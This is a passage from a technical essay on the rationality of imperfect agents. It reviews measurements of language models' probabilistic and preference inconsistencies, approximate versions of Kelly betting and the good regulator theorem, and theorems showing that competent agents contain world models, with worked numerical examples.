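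Two sets of answers can each be calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the observed frequencies, and still be inconsistent with each other. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a forecaster who gives an event A a probability of 1 whenever it happens and 0 whenever it doesn't, but always gives not-A a probability of 0.5. If A happens half the time, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities of A and not-A never add up to 1.

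Moving inconsistent credences to the nearest coherent ones, by straight-line distance, always reduces their squared error, but the guaranteed reduction is small. In the rain example, the total squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. This gain of 0.005 is the sum of the squared corrections, so it becomes negligible as the inconsistency shrinks.

### How language models make choices

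Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on several families of language models. For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in the opposite order, and counted a changed answer as a violation. For transitivity, they asked about every pair from a set of three options. For continuity, they offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. For independence, they mixed both options with the same third lottery and checked whether the choice stayed the same. Models that reasoned step by step before answering satisfied the axioms consistently more often than models that didn't.

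These scores can't serve as an ε because they are shares of tests passed, so reversing a near-tie counts as much as reversing an obvious choice. In the continuity and independence tests, the model was also told to maximise its monetary gain, so passing them mostly shows that it can calculate expected values. The completeness test counts "incomparable" as a failure, but a preferential gap need not be a mistake, as discussed in the previous section.

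Some of the team's other results suggest that models with high scores have larger inconsistencies that the scores miss. When the team asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell an object such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for the same object, the average selling price was lower than the average buying price in every model tested. A trader who could make a model trade at those prices would sell it the mug and buy it back for less. Prompts that told the small model Qwen3-4B to act afraid lowered its axiom scores only modestly, so its preferences were fairly consistent with or without them. But the prompts changed those preferences greatly. The model normally gambled when the gamble had the higher expected value, but when told to act afraid it hardly gambled at all.

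The answers also don't always reliably indicate preferences. When Qwen3-4B was asked to choose between 20 and 30 dollars, it reasoned that it should answer "indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but then chose the 30 dollars.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models twelve sets of moral dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 cases, the option that a model chose more often in each pair fitted a single ranking of moral principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a ranking in ten of its twelve sets. Models both fitted a ranking and followed it at least 90% of the time in only eight of the 60 cases.

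Language models appear most consistent in shopping tasks. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods and found that ignoring differences of less than 0.3% of the budget was enough, on average, to remove all contradictions. However, tests with two goods and few budgets leave little room for contradictions. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

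### Dutch books against language models

Andrews and Sarkar measured sure losses directly. They showed 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sixty days of returns for a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date, asking each question in a separate session. One set of answers gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A trader who bought a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sold a third of a ticket on the wide one at these prices would gain 0.011 for certain.

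GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, losing an average of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent and lost 0.199. By the theorem above, its forecasts were on average about 20 percentage points away from any coherent set on at least one event. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

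Random variation explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times, and averaging the repetitions helped only modestly. Context mattered far more. Irrelevant remarks from the person asking, such as mentioning that they'd had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%, raised the loss, in some cases about tenfold. The loss nearly vanished when the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single prompt, so the model could produce coherent forecasts but didn't when the questions came separately.

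Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for why a model's probabilities differ between contexts. Suppose half of the training texts assert a claim and half deny it, and 60% of the formal texts but only 40% of the informal ones assert it. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in reply to formal questions and 0.4 in reply to informal ones. A trader can then buy a ticket on the claim at 0.4 in an informal conversation and sell it at 0.6 in a formal one. More training data won't close the gap, because the model already predicts the texts correctly. The gap is unjustified even if style is evidence about who is writing, because a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

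In experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that answers in a single format were close to coherent, but a bettor could earn up to 0.15 per unit staked by combining bets across formats or on a claim and its negation. Kato describes similar problems in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Li and colleagues found that the sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, which amounts to a sure loss of 0.032 when the stakes total 1.

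A model's stated probabilities might not match the information inside it, so *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses classifiers trained to read from a model's internal activations how strongly it treats a statement as true, false or neither. It tests 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For each pair of statements P and x, it checks whether the readings for P, for x and for "given x, P" could come from one probability distribution. At most 0.21% of the pairs passed exactly for any combination of model and subject. But the typical correction needed was modest, with a median across models of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

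Each distance is a root-mean-square average over nine probabilities, so a single probability could be off by up to three times as much. The distances also depend on the classifier, and one of the alternatives gave larger departures from coherence. The low pass rate may be partly due to the logic the team chose, in which "given x, P" can never be more probable than P. Under ordinary conditional probability it can be, because x may be evidence for P.

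### What ε do the measurements support?

For separate questions about one stock on one day, an ε of 0.002 describes GPT-OSS-120B on average, but its loss was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. For other models on the same questions, ε is as high as 0.2. The studies therefore don't support a single value of ε for language models in general.

The loss measured on one set of questions also doesn't limit how large the same model's loss could be on others. Adding events to a test can raise the largest sure loss but never lower it. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks moving together, the average loss rose by 0.0024, more than the entire loss on the original questions. Losses also rose when they kept the number of questions fixed and linked them more closely. For returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average loss was between 0.007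 and 0.008. Checking all possible questions together is impractical because deciding whether a large set of logically linked claims is coherent is NP-complete, and no known method stays fast as the set grows.

Efforts to protect models from Dutch books have had mixed success beyond the relations they target. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its answers by betting related forecasts against each other. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated bettor, which cut their losses on negations about a hundredfold and brought some improvement on a logical pattern left out of training. Half of the first runs ended in uninformative answers, and preventing this required another term in the training objective. At 7 billion parameters, training produced nearly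 perfect coherence but also nearly total confidence on most questions. A model that is certain of everything can easily be coherent, so a falling ε may reflect overconfidence.

It is also unclear which of a model's answers should agree. Andrews suggests testing a model within one role at a time, because there is no obvious reason for it to give the same probabilities when playing a pessimist as when playing an optimist. This is reasonable for role-play, but a company that relies on one model across thousands of separate sessions can still be harmed by inconsistencies between sessions.

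There is even less evidence about preferences. None of these experiments measures the ε in Chambers and Echenique's theorem, which concerns how an agent values every compound lottery (a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries). The continuity test comes closest, since it locates a model's switching point to within five percentage points. Repeating that test with compound lotteries, without telling the model to maximise money, would give a first estimate of ε.

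## What would selection theorems for imperfect agents say?

If agents can be this inconsistent, it matters how strongly natural selection, competition for profit or neural network training pushes them towards consistency. John Wentworth set out a research programme on such questions in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a selection process like these will favour in a broad class of environments.

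A selection theorem typically assumes some features of an agent and derives others. Wentworth wants to know which parts an agent has, such as goals and a model of the world, and what mathematical object describes each part. He also wants to know how the parts exchange information and how they relate to the physical system that runs the agent. His main example is the coherence theorems, which assume that an agent deals with its environment only through bets. Thornley disputes what these theorems establish.

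Wentworth notes in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) that most existing selection theorems are about exact optimality. They show that an agent that doesn't fit the theorem's description does strictly worse than some other agent. To conclude that real agents fit the description, we must also assume that selection finds the better agent. In *Some existing selection theorems*, he expects selection to produce the predicted kind of agent "at least approximately", but a theorem about exact optima doesn't justify that expectation. Selection can leave agents short of the optimum. For example, a firm can waste 1% of its revenue for decades if its rivals waste 2%, and a developer stops training a network when the budget runs out.

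Some other assumptions fail by more than a little. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) lists what a simple coherence theorem requires, including a resource that agents can measure and exchange freely, and actions that amount to bets on it. Reproductive fitness, for example, is a useful label in biology, but animals can't exchange it. Even financial markets, which are very hard to exploit, generally don't behave like a single expected utility maximiser. Wentworth attributes this to a market's internal state, which nobody can bet on.

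Thomas Kwa has proposed approximate versions of three selection theorems, which would ideally describe humans, companies, animals and machine-learning systems as they really are:

- Kelly betting: an agent whose strategy differs from the Kelly strategy by at least ε almost surely falls behind a Kelly bettor, at a rate that depends on ε.
- Expected utility: an agent that satisfies weakened von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms makes choices that are likely under Boltzmann rationality, a model in which an option's probability rises exponentially with its utility.
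- The good regulator theorem: an approximately optimal regulator is equivalent to something that approximately models the variables in its environment.

Kwa thought such results might be easy to prove, and for simple bets the first one is.

### Betting close to the Kelly stake

The Kelly criterion concerns an agent that faces a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of its wealth on each. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth achieves the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. The result only predicts which agents will end up with most of the money. As Wentworth points out, it doesn't give anyone a reason to care about the logarithm of wealth.

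Suppose the agent wins an even-money bet 60% of the time. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth, its average log growth per bet is 0.6 ln(1+f) + 0.4 ln(1−f), which is highest at f = 0.2.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Shortfall | Typical wealth of a 20% bettor relative to this agent after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0201 | 0 | 1 |
| 21% | 0.0201 | 0.00005 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 0.0188 | 0.0013 | 3.8 |
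| 30% | 0.0147 | 0.0054 | about 220 |

The shortfall grows roughly with the square of the deviation, because the growth curve has zero slope at its peak. The first term that matters is therefore the curvature, which is −0.6/1.2² − 0.4/0.8², or about −1.04. A stake that misses the peak by d reduces growth by about half of 1.04 times d², or 0.52d². For a deviation of 0.1 this gives 0.0052, close to the true 0.0054. *On Feedback Control in Kelly Betting* (Hsieh, 2020) uses the same kind of approximation to turn Kelly's problem into a quadratic one with an explicit solution. The approximation breaks down far from the peak, where an agent that stakes 40% loses money in the long run even though every bet is in its favour.

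For even-money bets, the shortfall also has an exact lower limit. An agent that stakes f acts as a Kelly bettor would if the chance of winning were (1+f)/2. Its shortfall equals the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the true chance and that one. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least twice the squared difference between the two chances, or d²/2 for a stake that differs from the Kelly stake by d. An agent that always misses the Kelly stake by at least ε therefore falls behind by at least ε²/2 per bet in the long run, as Kwa conjectured.

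Read in the other direction, this is a stable selection theorem: an agent whose growth rate is within δ of the best must stake within √(2δ) of the Kelly fraction. But the square root makes the bound shrink slowly as δ falls. A growth rate within 0.001 of the best only guarantees a stake within about 4.5 percentage points of the Kelly fraction, and narrowing that range tenfold requires a growth rate a hundred times closer to the best.

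Luck weakens the selection further. If two agents face the same wins and losses, the average gap between their log wealth after n bets is proportional to d²n, while the random variation in that gap is proportional to d√n. A Kelly bettor needs about 380 bets against an agent that stakes 30%, and about 38,000 against one that stakes 21%, before its average lead matches one standard deviation of luck. At that point, it is ahead with a probability of roughly 84%.

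Wentworth expects the most important future theorems to concern "broad" optima, where small changes to an agent's parameters barely reduce its performance, because selection can't find an optimum surrounded by poor designs. The Kelly stake is a broad optimum. But the broader an optimum is, the less we can infer from an agent's survival about how close the agent is to it.

Kwa's second proposal is harder to make precise, because whether the likelihood is high depends on which choices the agent faces. By the approximate expected utility theorem discussed earlier, an agent with three possible prizes and an ε of 0.02 never picks an option that is worse by more than 0.08 according to the nearby expected utility function. A Boltzmann chooser whose odds of picking the better option are e to the power of ten times the utility difference would pick the worse of two options 31% of the time when they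 differ by 0.08, so no single choice by the agent is very surprising. However, an agent that faces the same near-tie a hundred times might pick the worse option every time, and coin flips would then explain its choices better than the Boltzmann model does.

### The good regulator theorem

The third proposal starts from a theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. Air traffic control is one of their examples. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state.

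To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator randomises between responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever of those outcomes is more common overall would make outcomes more predictable, so the regulator isn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss.

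Conant and Ashby concluded that a successful and efficient regulator must make a model, and that this applies to the brain. Their paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people dispute whether it shows what its title claims. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. The proof assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly, and "model" only means that the regulator's response is a function of that state. A regulator that copies its input to its output would count as having a model, as would one that always does the same thing, if that works in every state.

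An approximate version of such a weak conclusion is not hard to prove, and Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved one in 2004. Suppose a regulator that ignores the state could remove at most one bit of entropy. If another regulator removes three bits, its responses must share at least two bits of information with the state. If it removes only 2.9, the minimum falls to 1.9, so the minimum drops by exactly as much as performance does. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) proves a related result for individual sequences of data, measuring a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The more a regulator reduces the complexity of the system's output, the more the result favours explanations in which regulator and world share a lot of information. Neither theorem needs an optimal regulator, but shared information is much less than most people mean by a model.

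### A regulator that has to remember

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator its information in two stages. The regulator first sees some data and stores a summary. Later it learns which decision it faces, and it must choose using only the summary and this new information. Wentworth also assumes that the regulator chooses optimally and stores no more information than this requires. Finally, the possible decisions must be varied enough that any two sets of data implying different probabilities for the system's state lead to different best choices in at least one decision. Under these conditions, the summary corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities that the data imply.

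Suppose a regulator reads a barometer in the morning and writes a note. In the afternoon, someone offers it a ticket that pays 1 if it rains the next day, at a price that could be anything from 0 to 1. If two readings imply chances of rain of 60% and 61%, then at a price of 0.605 the ticket is worth buying only after the second reading, so the regulator must write different notes for them. If two readings imply the same chance, the best decision is the same at every price, so a regulator that saves space writes the same note for both.

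A slightly suboptimal regulator might act on a chance of rain that is wrong by x. It then makes a mistake only when the price falls between that chance and the correct one. If all prices are equally likely, this happens with probability x and the regulator loses x/2 on the average mistake, so its expected loss is x²/2, again proportional to the square of the error. An exactly optimal regulator might need a different note for every possible reading. With a note that has only four possible values, for chances of 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%, the regulator is never wrong by more than 0.125 and its expected loss never exceeds 0.008.

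### The states a regulator can ignore

Coarse probabilities are a mild failure, because the regulator still tracks the weather. A regulator that is allowed some loss can also miss things entirely. Suppose a regulator manages a reservoir, and in 1% of weeks there is a flood upstream and it loses 1 unless it opens a gate. A regulator that ignores floods but handles all the other weeks perfectly loses 0.01 a week on average. A theorem about all regulators with an average loss of at most 0.01 has to cover this one, so no proof can show that they all model floods.

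Such a theorem can still limit how large the gaps are. If the average loss is at most 0.01, the states where the regulator's mistakes cause a loss of at least s have a total probability of at most 0.01/s. That is 1% for losses of at least 1 and 10% for losses of at least 0.1. The conclusion that the regulator rarely makes large mistakes is therefore stable, while the claim that it handles every possible state correctly is knife-edge. The bound doesn't identify the neglected states, so one regulator could ignore floods, another could ignore equally rare landslides, and both would satisfy it.

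Conant and Ashby's own measure, the entropy of the outcome, is stricter about rare failures. If an outcome is otherwise constant but goes wrong 1% of the time, its entropy is about 0.08 bits, so a tolerance of 0.01 bits allows failures only about 0.09% of the time. But entropy doesn't depend on how bad the failures are.

The probabilities are also those that held during selection. If floods later occur in half of all weeks, the regulator that ignores them will lose 0.5 a week. Wentworth also requires future theorems to concern "robust" optima, which tolerate small changes in the environment. This addresses part of the problem, but a change from 1% to 50% is not small.

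### Behaviour and internal structure

Kelly's theorem and the original 1970 good regulator theorem describe only what an agent does. If a lookup table and a weather simulator make identical decisions, these theorems do not distinguish between them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this point about the original theorem, Wentworth's first improvement of it and its own extension. Wentworth's full repair, however, describes what the regulator stores.

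Approximation weakens this structural conclusion more. Suppose the barometer has 100 equally likely readings, which imply chances of rain of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. An optimal regulator needs 100 different notes, and if it has no room for more, each note records only a chance of rain. A regulator that is allowed to lose 0.01 needs only four notes for its forecast. With the same amount of memory, it can combine each of these four with any of 25 values of something else. About 70% of its memory, measured in bits, can then be unrelated to rain, even though its decisions are nearly optimal.

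Relaxing only the memory condition is less harmful. If an optimal regulator's note uses half a bit more than the minimum, the note contains at most half a bit of information beyond the forecast. But large neural networks are rarely close to the minimum. With enough memory, a regulator can store all the morning's data and wait to work out a forecast until it receives the price.

Wentworth believes that large evolved agents in complex environments have separate modules for goals, world models and search, and he hopes to prove it from the breadth of optima. One of his arguments measures a peak's width by the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives. The determinant is largest when parameters don't interact, so he concludes that modular designs have the broadest peaks. This seems backwards, because a larger determinant means a narrower peak. If two parameters each have a curvature of 1,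 the region within a given loss of the peak is 2.3 times larger when their interaction is 0.9 than when it is zero, because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other. His other arguments don't depend on this calculation. They include simulations in which modular systems evolved when the goals varied in a modular way.

Weaker structural claims are more robust to imperfection. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with low average regret on suitable prediction tasks must remember most of the distinctions those tasks reward. The proof does not assume that the agent's memory is minimal. Such a result can show that the agent stores certain information, but not what else it stores or how it organises its memory.

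## Must a competent but imperfect agent contain a model of its world?

A regulator with one job, such as managing a reservoir, can get by with a few crude distinctions, but an agent that does well under many different conditions needs to know more. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions in many altered versions of one environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. Unlike a list of correlations, a causal model predicts what happens when someone intervenes, for example by setting a variable to a certain value.

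The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 for correctly predicting whether it will rain, and someone intervenes to prevent rain with a probability q that the agent knows. If the chance of rain without the intervention is P, the chance with it is (1−q)P, and an optimal agent stops predicting rain when this falls below a half. If it switches at q = 0.25, P must be 2/3. To find out whether air pressure influences rain, we can force the pressure to a different value and check whether the switching point moves. With enough mixtures of such interventions, the agent's decisions determine the causal structure and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility.

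An agent whose regret is at most δ can switch too early or too late, but only where its two options differ in expected utility by at most δ. In the rain example, with δ = 0.02, the inferred P is wrong by at most about 0.013. Richens and Everitt prove that the error is proportional to the regret when the regret is small, so the theorem is stable. Conversely, an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can find decisions whose regret is proportional to the model's error.

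The theorem covers "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where a variable changes how much a payoff varies but never its average. Environments close to an exception are also a problem, because an agent can satisfy the regret bound while ignoring a variable that never changes the difference in expected utility between two decisions by more than δ. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not influence the environment. This is reasonable for forecasting or classifying images, but it excludes robots and most other agents that act in the world.

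### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) dropped this restriction and varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in and never chooses at random.

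A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which might be to reach a certain state eventually or to get a certain result on the next step. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and the agent needs to complete only one. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best achievable. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

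Suppose we want to know the probability P that a robot's gripper picks up a block when it tries. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the left button, then try 50 times and succeed at most k times.
- Press the right button, then try 50 times and succeed more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the gripper works, so its best strategy is to press the button for the more likely alternative. An optimal robot presses right when k is small and switches to left when k reaches the median number of successes, which differs from 50P by at most 1. Dividing the switching point by 50 therefore gives an estimate of P.

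An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong k, but it can't be far off. Pressing left is compatible with a failure rate of δ only if the chance of at most k successes is at least 1−δ times the chance of more than k. At the switching point, the chance of at most that many successes and the chance of at least that many must therefore both be (1−δ)/(2−δ) or more. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then limits the error. Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the button uses one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. In terms of depth, the estimate of P is wrong by at most

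√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, we can compare this bound with the largest error that the robot's choices actually allow, which follows from the exact binomial probabilities:

| Failure rate δ | Error bound | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The failure rate has surprisingly little effect on the bound. Most of the bound comes from the limited depth, so it is above zero even for a perfect agent. For any failure rate below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows. With a failure rate of 0.9, a depth of 901 brings it back down to 0.075.

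But a real agent's failure rate usually rises with depth. If an agent is 99% as reliable as the best agent on each sub-goal, 1−δ falls to about 0.99ⁿ at depth n. The error bound for P = 0.5 then reaches its minimum of 0.12 at a depth of about 100 and rises for deeper goals. The true error could be much smaller, because an agent that carries out its plan poorly may still choose the right action.

### Rare events and immediate goals

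An agent with a low failure rate can miss rare events entirely, like the reservoir regulator that ignored floods. If a flood has a 1% chance of following some action, 50 attempts will most likely produce no floods, so a robot that considers floods impossible presses the correct button for every k. With a failure rate of 0.1, an agent can treat floods as impossible on any goal with fewer than 75 attempts. For an event with a chance of one in a thousand, it can do so on any goal with fewer than 747 attempts.

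Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model if it only pursues immediate goals, such as "be in one of these states after the next step". It only has to know which action is best for each set of states, which isn't enough to reveal the probabilities of the next state. For example, if the action makes no difference 99.9% of the time in a second environment, which otherwise works like the original, the best action for each set of states stays the same, but the probabilities can be almost anything.

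Short horizons only partly explain this. As the previous section showed, even a regulator that acts only once needs an accurate forecast if it might have to buy or refuse a rain ticket at any price. Immediate goals lack anything like a price, because they only compare actions with each other. In the robot's goals, k acts as the price.

### Agents that fail some goals completely

A realistic agent might do very well at some goals and always fail at others, in which case its worst-case failure rate is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Richens and colleagues tested whether they could still recover a model from such agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The agents failed some goals completely, however much training they had. Even so, for goals of depth 200, the average error in the recovered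 probabilities fell from 0.155 after 500 steps to 0.031 after 10,000.

These errors are about what we would expect from the training data alone. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly over the 100 combinations of state and action, the agent sees each combination 100 times. With five equally likely outcomes, the observed frequencies would be wrong by about 0.03 on average, compared with 0.14 after 500 steps. So the method seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

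However, Richens and colleagues designed these agents to estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. The method had no access to those estimates, so the experiment is good evidence that the method can find a model from behaviour alone. It is not evidence that an agent designed without a model would develop one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained systems choose actions at random, with some more likely than others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents as long as the failure rate is below a half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a button succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, so it can have a failure rate of a half without knowing anything about P. For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the paper's bound is 0.12 at a failure rate of 0.1, 0.18 at 0.4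 and 0.27 at 0.49.

The same bound holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right state and try the right action as often as necessary. It needs knowledge only to choose which button to press at the start.

Cifuentes points out that the agent can achieve such a goal without noticing that it has, because the goals refer to the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees all states as identical could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer.

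Another of Cifuentes's theorems uses much simpler goals. Each can be met by only two sequences, a streak of successes or a streak of failures, whereas "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" can be met by more than 500 trillion. Suppose an optimal agent prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row. Then the probability of success, P, is at most (1−P)⁷ and at least (1−P)⁸, so it lies between 0.188 and 0.203. The error also shrinks faster as the streaks get longer, roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

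The disadvantage is that long streaks almost never happen. If P is 0.5, even the best agent has a chance of about one in 10¹⁵ of getting 50 failures in a row. No test could establish that an agent achieves 90% of that chance, and no training process would reward it for doing so. In each of the robot's goals, by contrast, one of the two alternatives has a chance of at least a half.

### Agents that are competent only in places

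Later work also drops the assumption that the agent is competent at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers one transition at a time and assumes that the agent rarely fails at short goals involving that transition. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) consider only an agent's affordances, the actions that reliably do what the agent intends in a given situation. They prove that an agent that plans well with these actions must have a partial model that covers them, though the agent needn't know what any other action would do.

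The theorem also allows the agent's regret to exceed a set limit with some small probability on each task. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the agent exceeds it on 5% of tasks, and each goal involves 50 attempts. The chance of overestimating a transition probability by more than 0.18 is then at most about 3%, and the same bound applies to underestimating it by that much.

The proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which is unrealistic. Suppose the gripper works half the time but the robot believes it works 70% of the time. The robot then presses the wrong button for every k from 25 to 34, which is ten of the 51 possible goals. If it failed 20% of goals independently, the chance of failing those ten would be about one in ten million, but here a single false belief causes all ten failures. The independence assumption therefore makes a consistent but false model look almost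 impossible, even though this is one of the most likely ways for a real agent to be wrong.

### Average regret

Nayebi avoids this problem by starting from the agent's average regret over all the goals. The proof treats each goal as a bet with two options. Suppose the better option wins with probability ½+m and the other with probability ½−m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. Its chance of winning is ½+m−2mw. The shortfall is 2mw, and dividing it by the best achievable chance gives the regret:

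δ = 2mw / (½+m) = w · 4m/(1+2m).

If the options win 80% and 20% of the time, m is 0.3 and the fraction 4m/(1+2m) is 0.75. A regret of 0.05 then means the agent makes the wrong bet with probability about 0.07. If the options win 51% and 49% of the time, the fraction is only 0.04, so the agent could always make the wrong bet and still have regret below 0.05.

To estimate P, Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" for every k from 0 to n, subtracts a half and divides by n, which here is the number of attempts. Each wrong bet moves the estimate by 1/n. The robot that believed in a 70% success rate made ten wrong bets out of 50 attempts, so the estimate is wrong by about 0.2. The proof separates the near-ties, where m is below some cutoff γ, from the other bets. Regret says nothing about the near-ties, but there are only about √n of them. For the rest, it limits the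 probability of a wrong bet. If the average regret is at most δ̄, the average error over all transitions is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term proportional to 1/n,

where t = √((1+2γ)/(1−2γ)), c = 4γ/(1+2γ), and γ can be any number between 0 and ½. With 1,000 attempts, an average regret of 0.01 and γ = 0.2, the three terms are 0.048, 0.018 and about 0.004, for a total of 0.07. With 50 attempts and an average regret of 0.1, the total is about 0.46. This is nearly vacuous, because guessing 0.5 every time is never wrong by more than 0.5.

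Averaging over all transitions causes a further problem in large worlds. The probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so in a world with 1,000 states the average transition probability is 0.001. An agent that believes every transition is impossible will always bet on "at most k". It is wrong only when k is below the expected number of successes, which happens for about one bet in a thousand, so its average regret is about 0.001 even though it knows nothing about how its world works. Low average regret is evidence of a model only if it is well below one divided by the number of states, or if the tests concentrate on transitions that actually happen.

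Nayebi also proves results for agents that can't see the true state, using goals that refer only to observations. Even optimal bets on whether an event will happen don't reveal its probability, because an agent bets the same way whether the chance is 60% or 90%. The probability can be estimated if the agent must repeatedly choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery, with a different known chance of winning each time. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error could be as large as 0.15.

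### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. This is a weak sense of "contain". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly.

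A lookup table could satisfy the proof. The 20-state environment has 2,000 possible transitions, and each needs 51 goals, one for each k from 0 to 50, so a table with about 100,000 entries could store the correct button for every goal. Anyone could recover the transition probabilities from the table, but the agent would only look up one entry at a time.

The best argument that real agents do more than this is that the number of possible goals grows too quickly with depth for any table to hold an answer for each. An agent that handles new goals well must therefore compute its answers from something more compact, and a reusable model of the world is an obvious candidate. The argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem, which has no condition on the agent's size or on whether it has met a goal before.

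Evidence that an agent uses a world model has to come from inside the agent. Interpretability researchers look for representations of the world in a neural network's activations, then change them and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's policy depends on its activations, so the activations must contain the information in the model, but their theorem doesn't show where that information is or what form it takes.

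The recovered model also describes the world, and may not match what the agent believes. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly can fail the competence condition, and the method may then miss what the agent knows. Richens and colleagues show that if we instead assume the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes. This version would be more useful for checking an AI system for false beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

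Finally, the model leaves out some causal knowledge. If two variables change in the same time step, an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which one influences the other, whereas the agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem must know this. Nayebi shows that the recovered probabilities also don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that in one world a hidden coin toss determines the next state, whichever of two actions the agent takes, and that in another world one of the actions reverses the result of the toss. In both worlds, each action leads to each state half the time, but only in the second would switching actions have changed the outcome.

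### Worlds that are large, changing or irreversible

The theorems that recover transition probabilities still assume that the world is finite, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

A finite world can still be too large for the theorems to be informative. If an action has 1,000 equally likely results, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can treat every one of them as impossible unless its goals involve at least 747 attempts.

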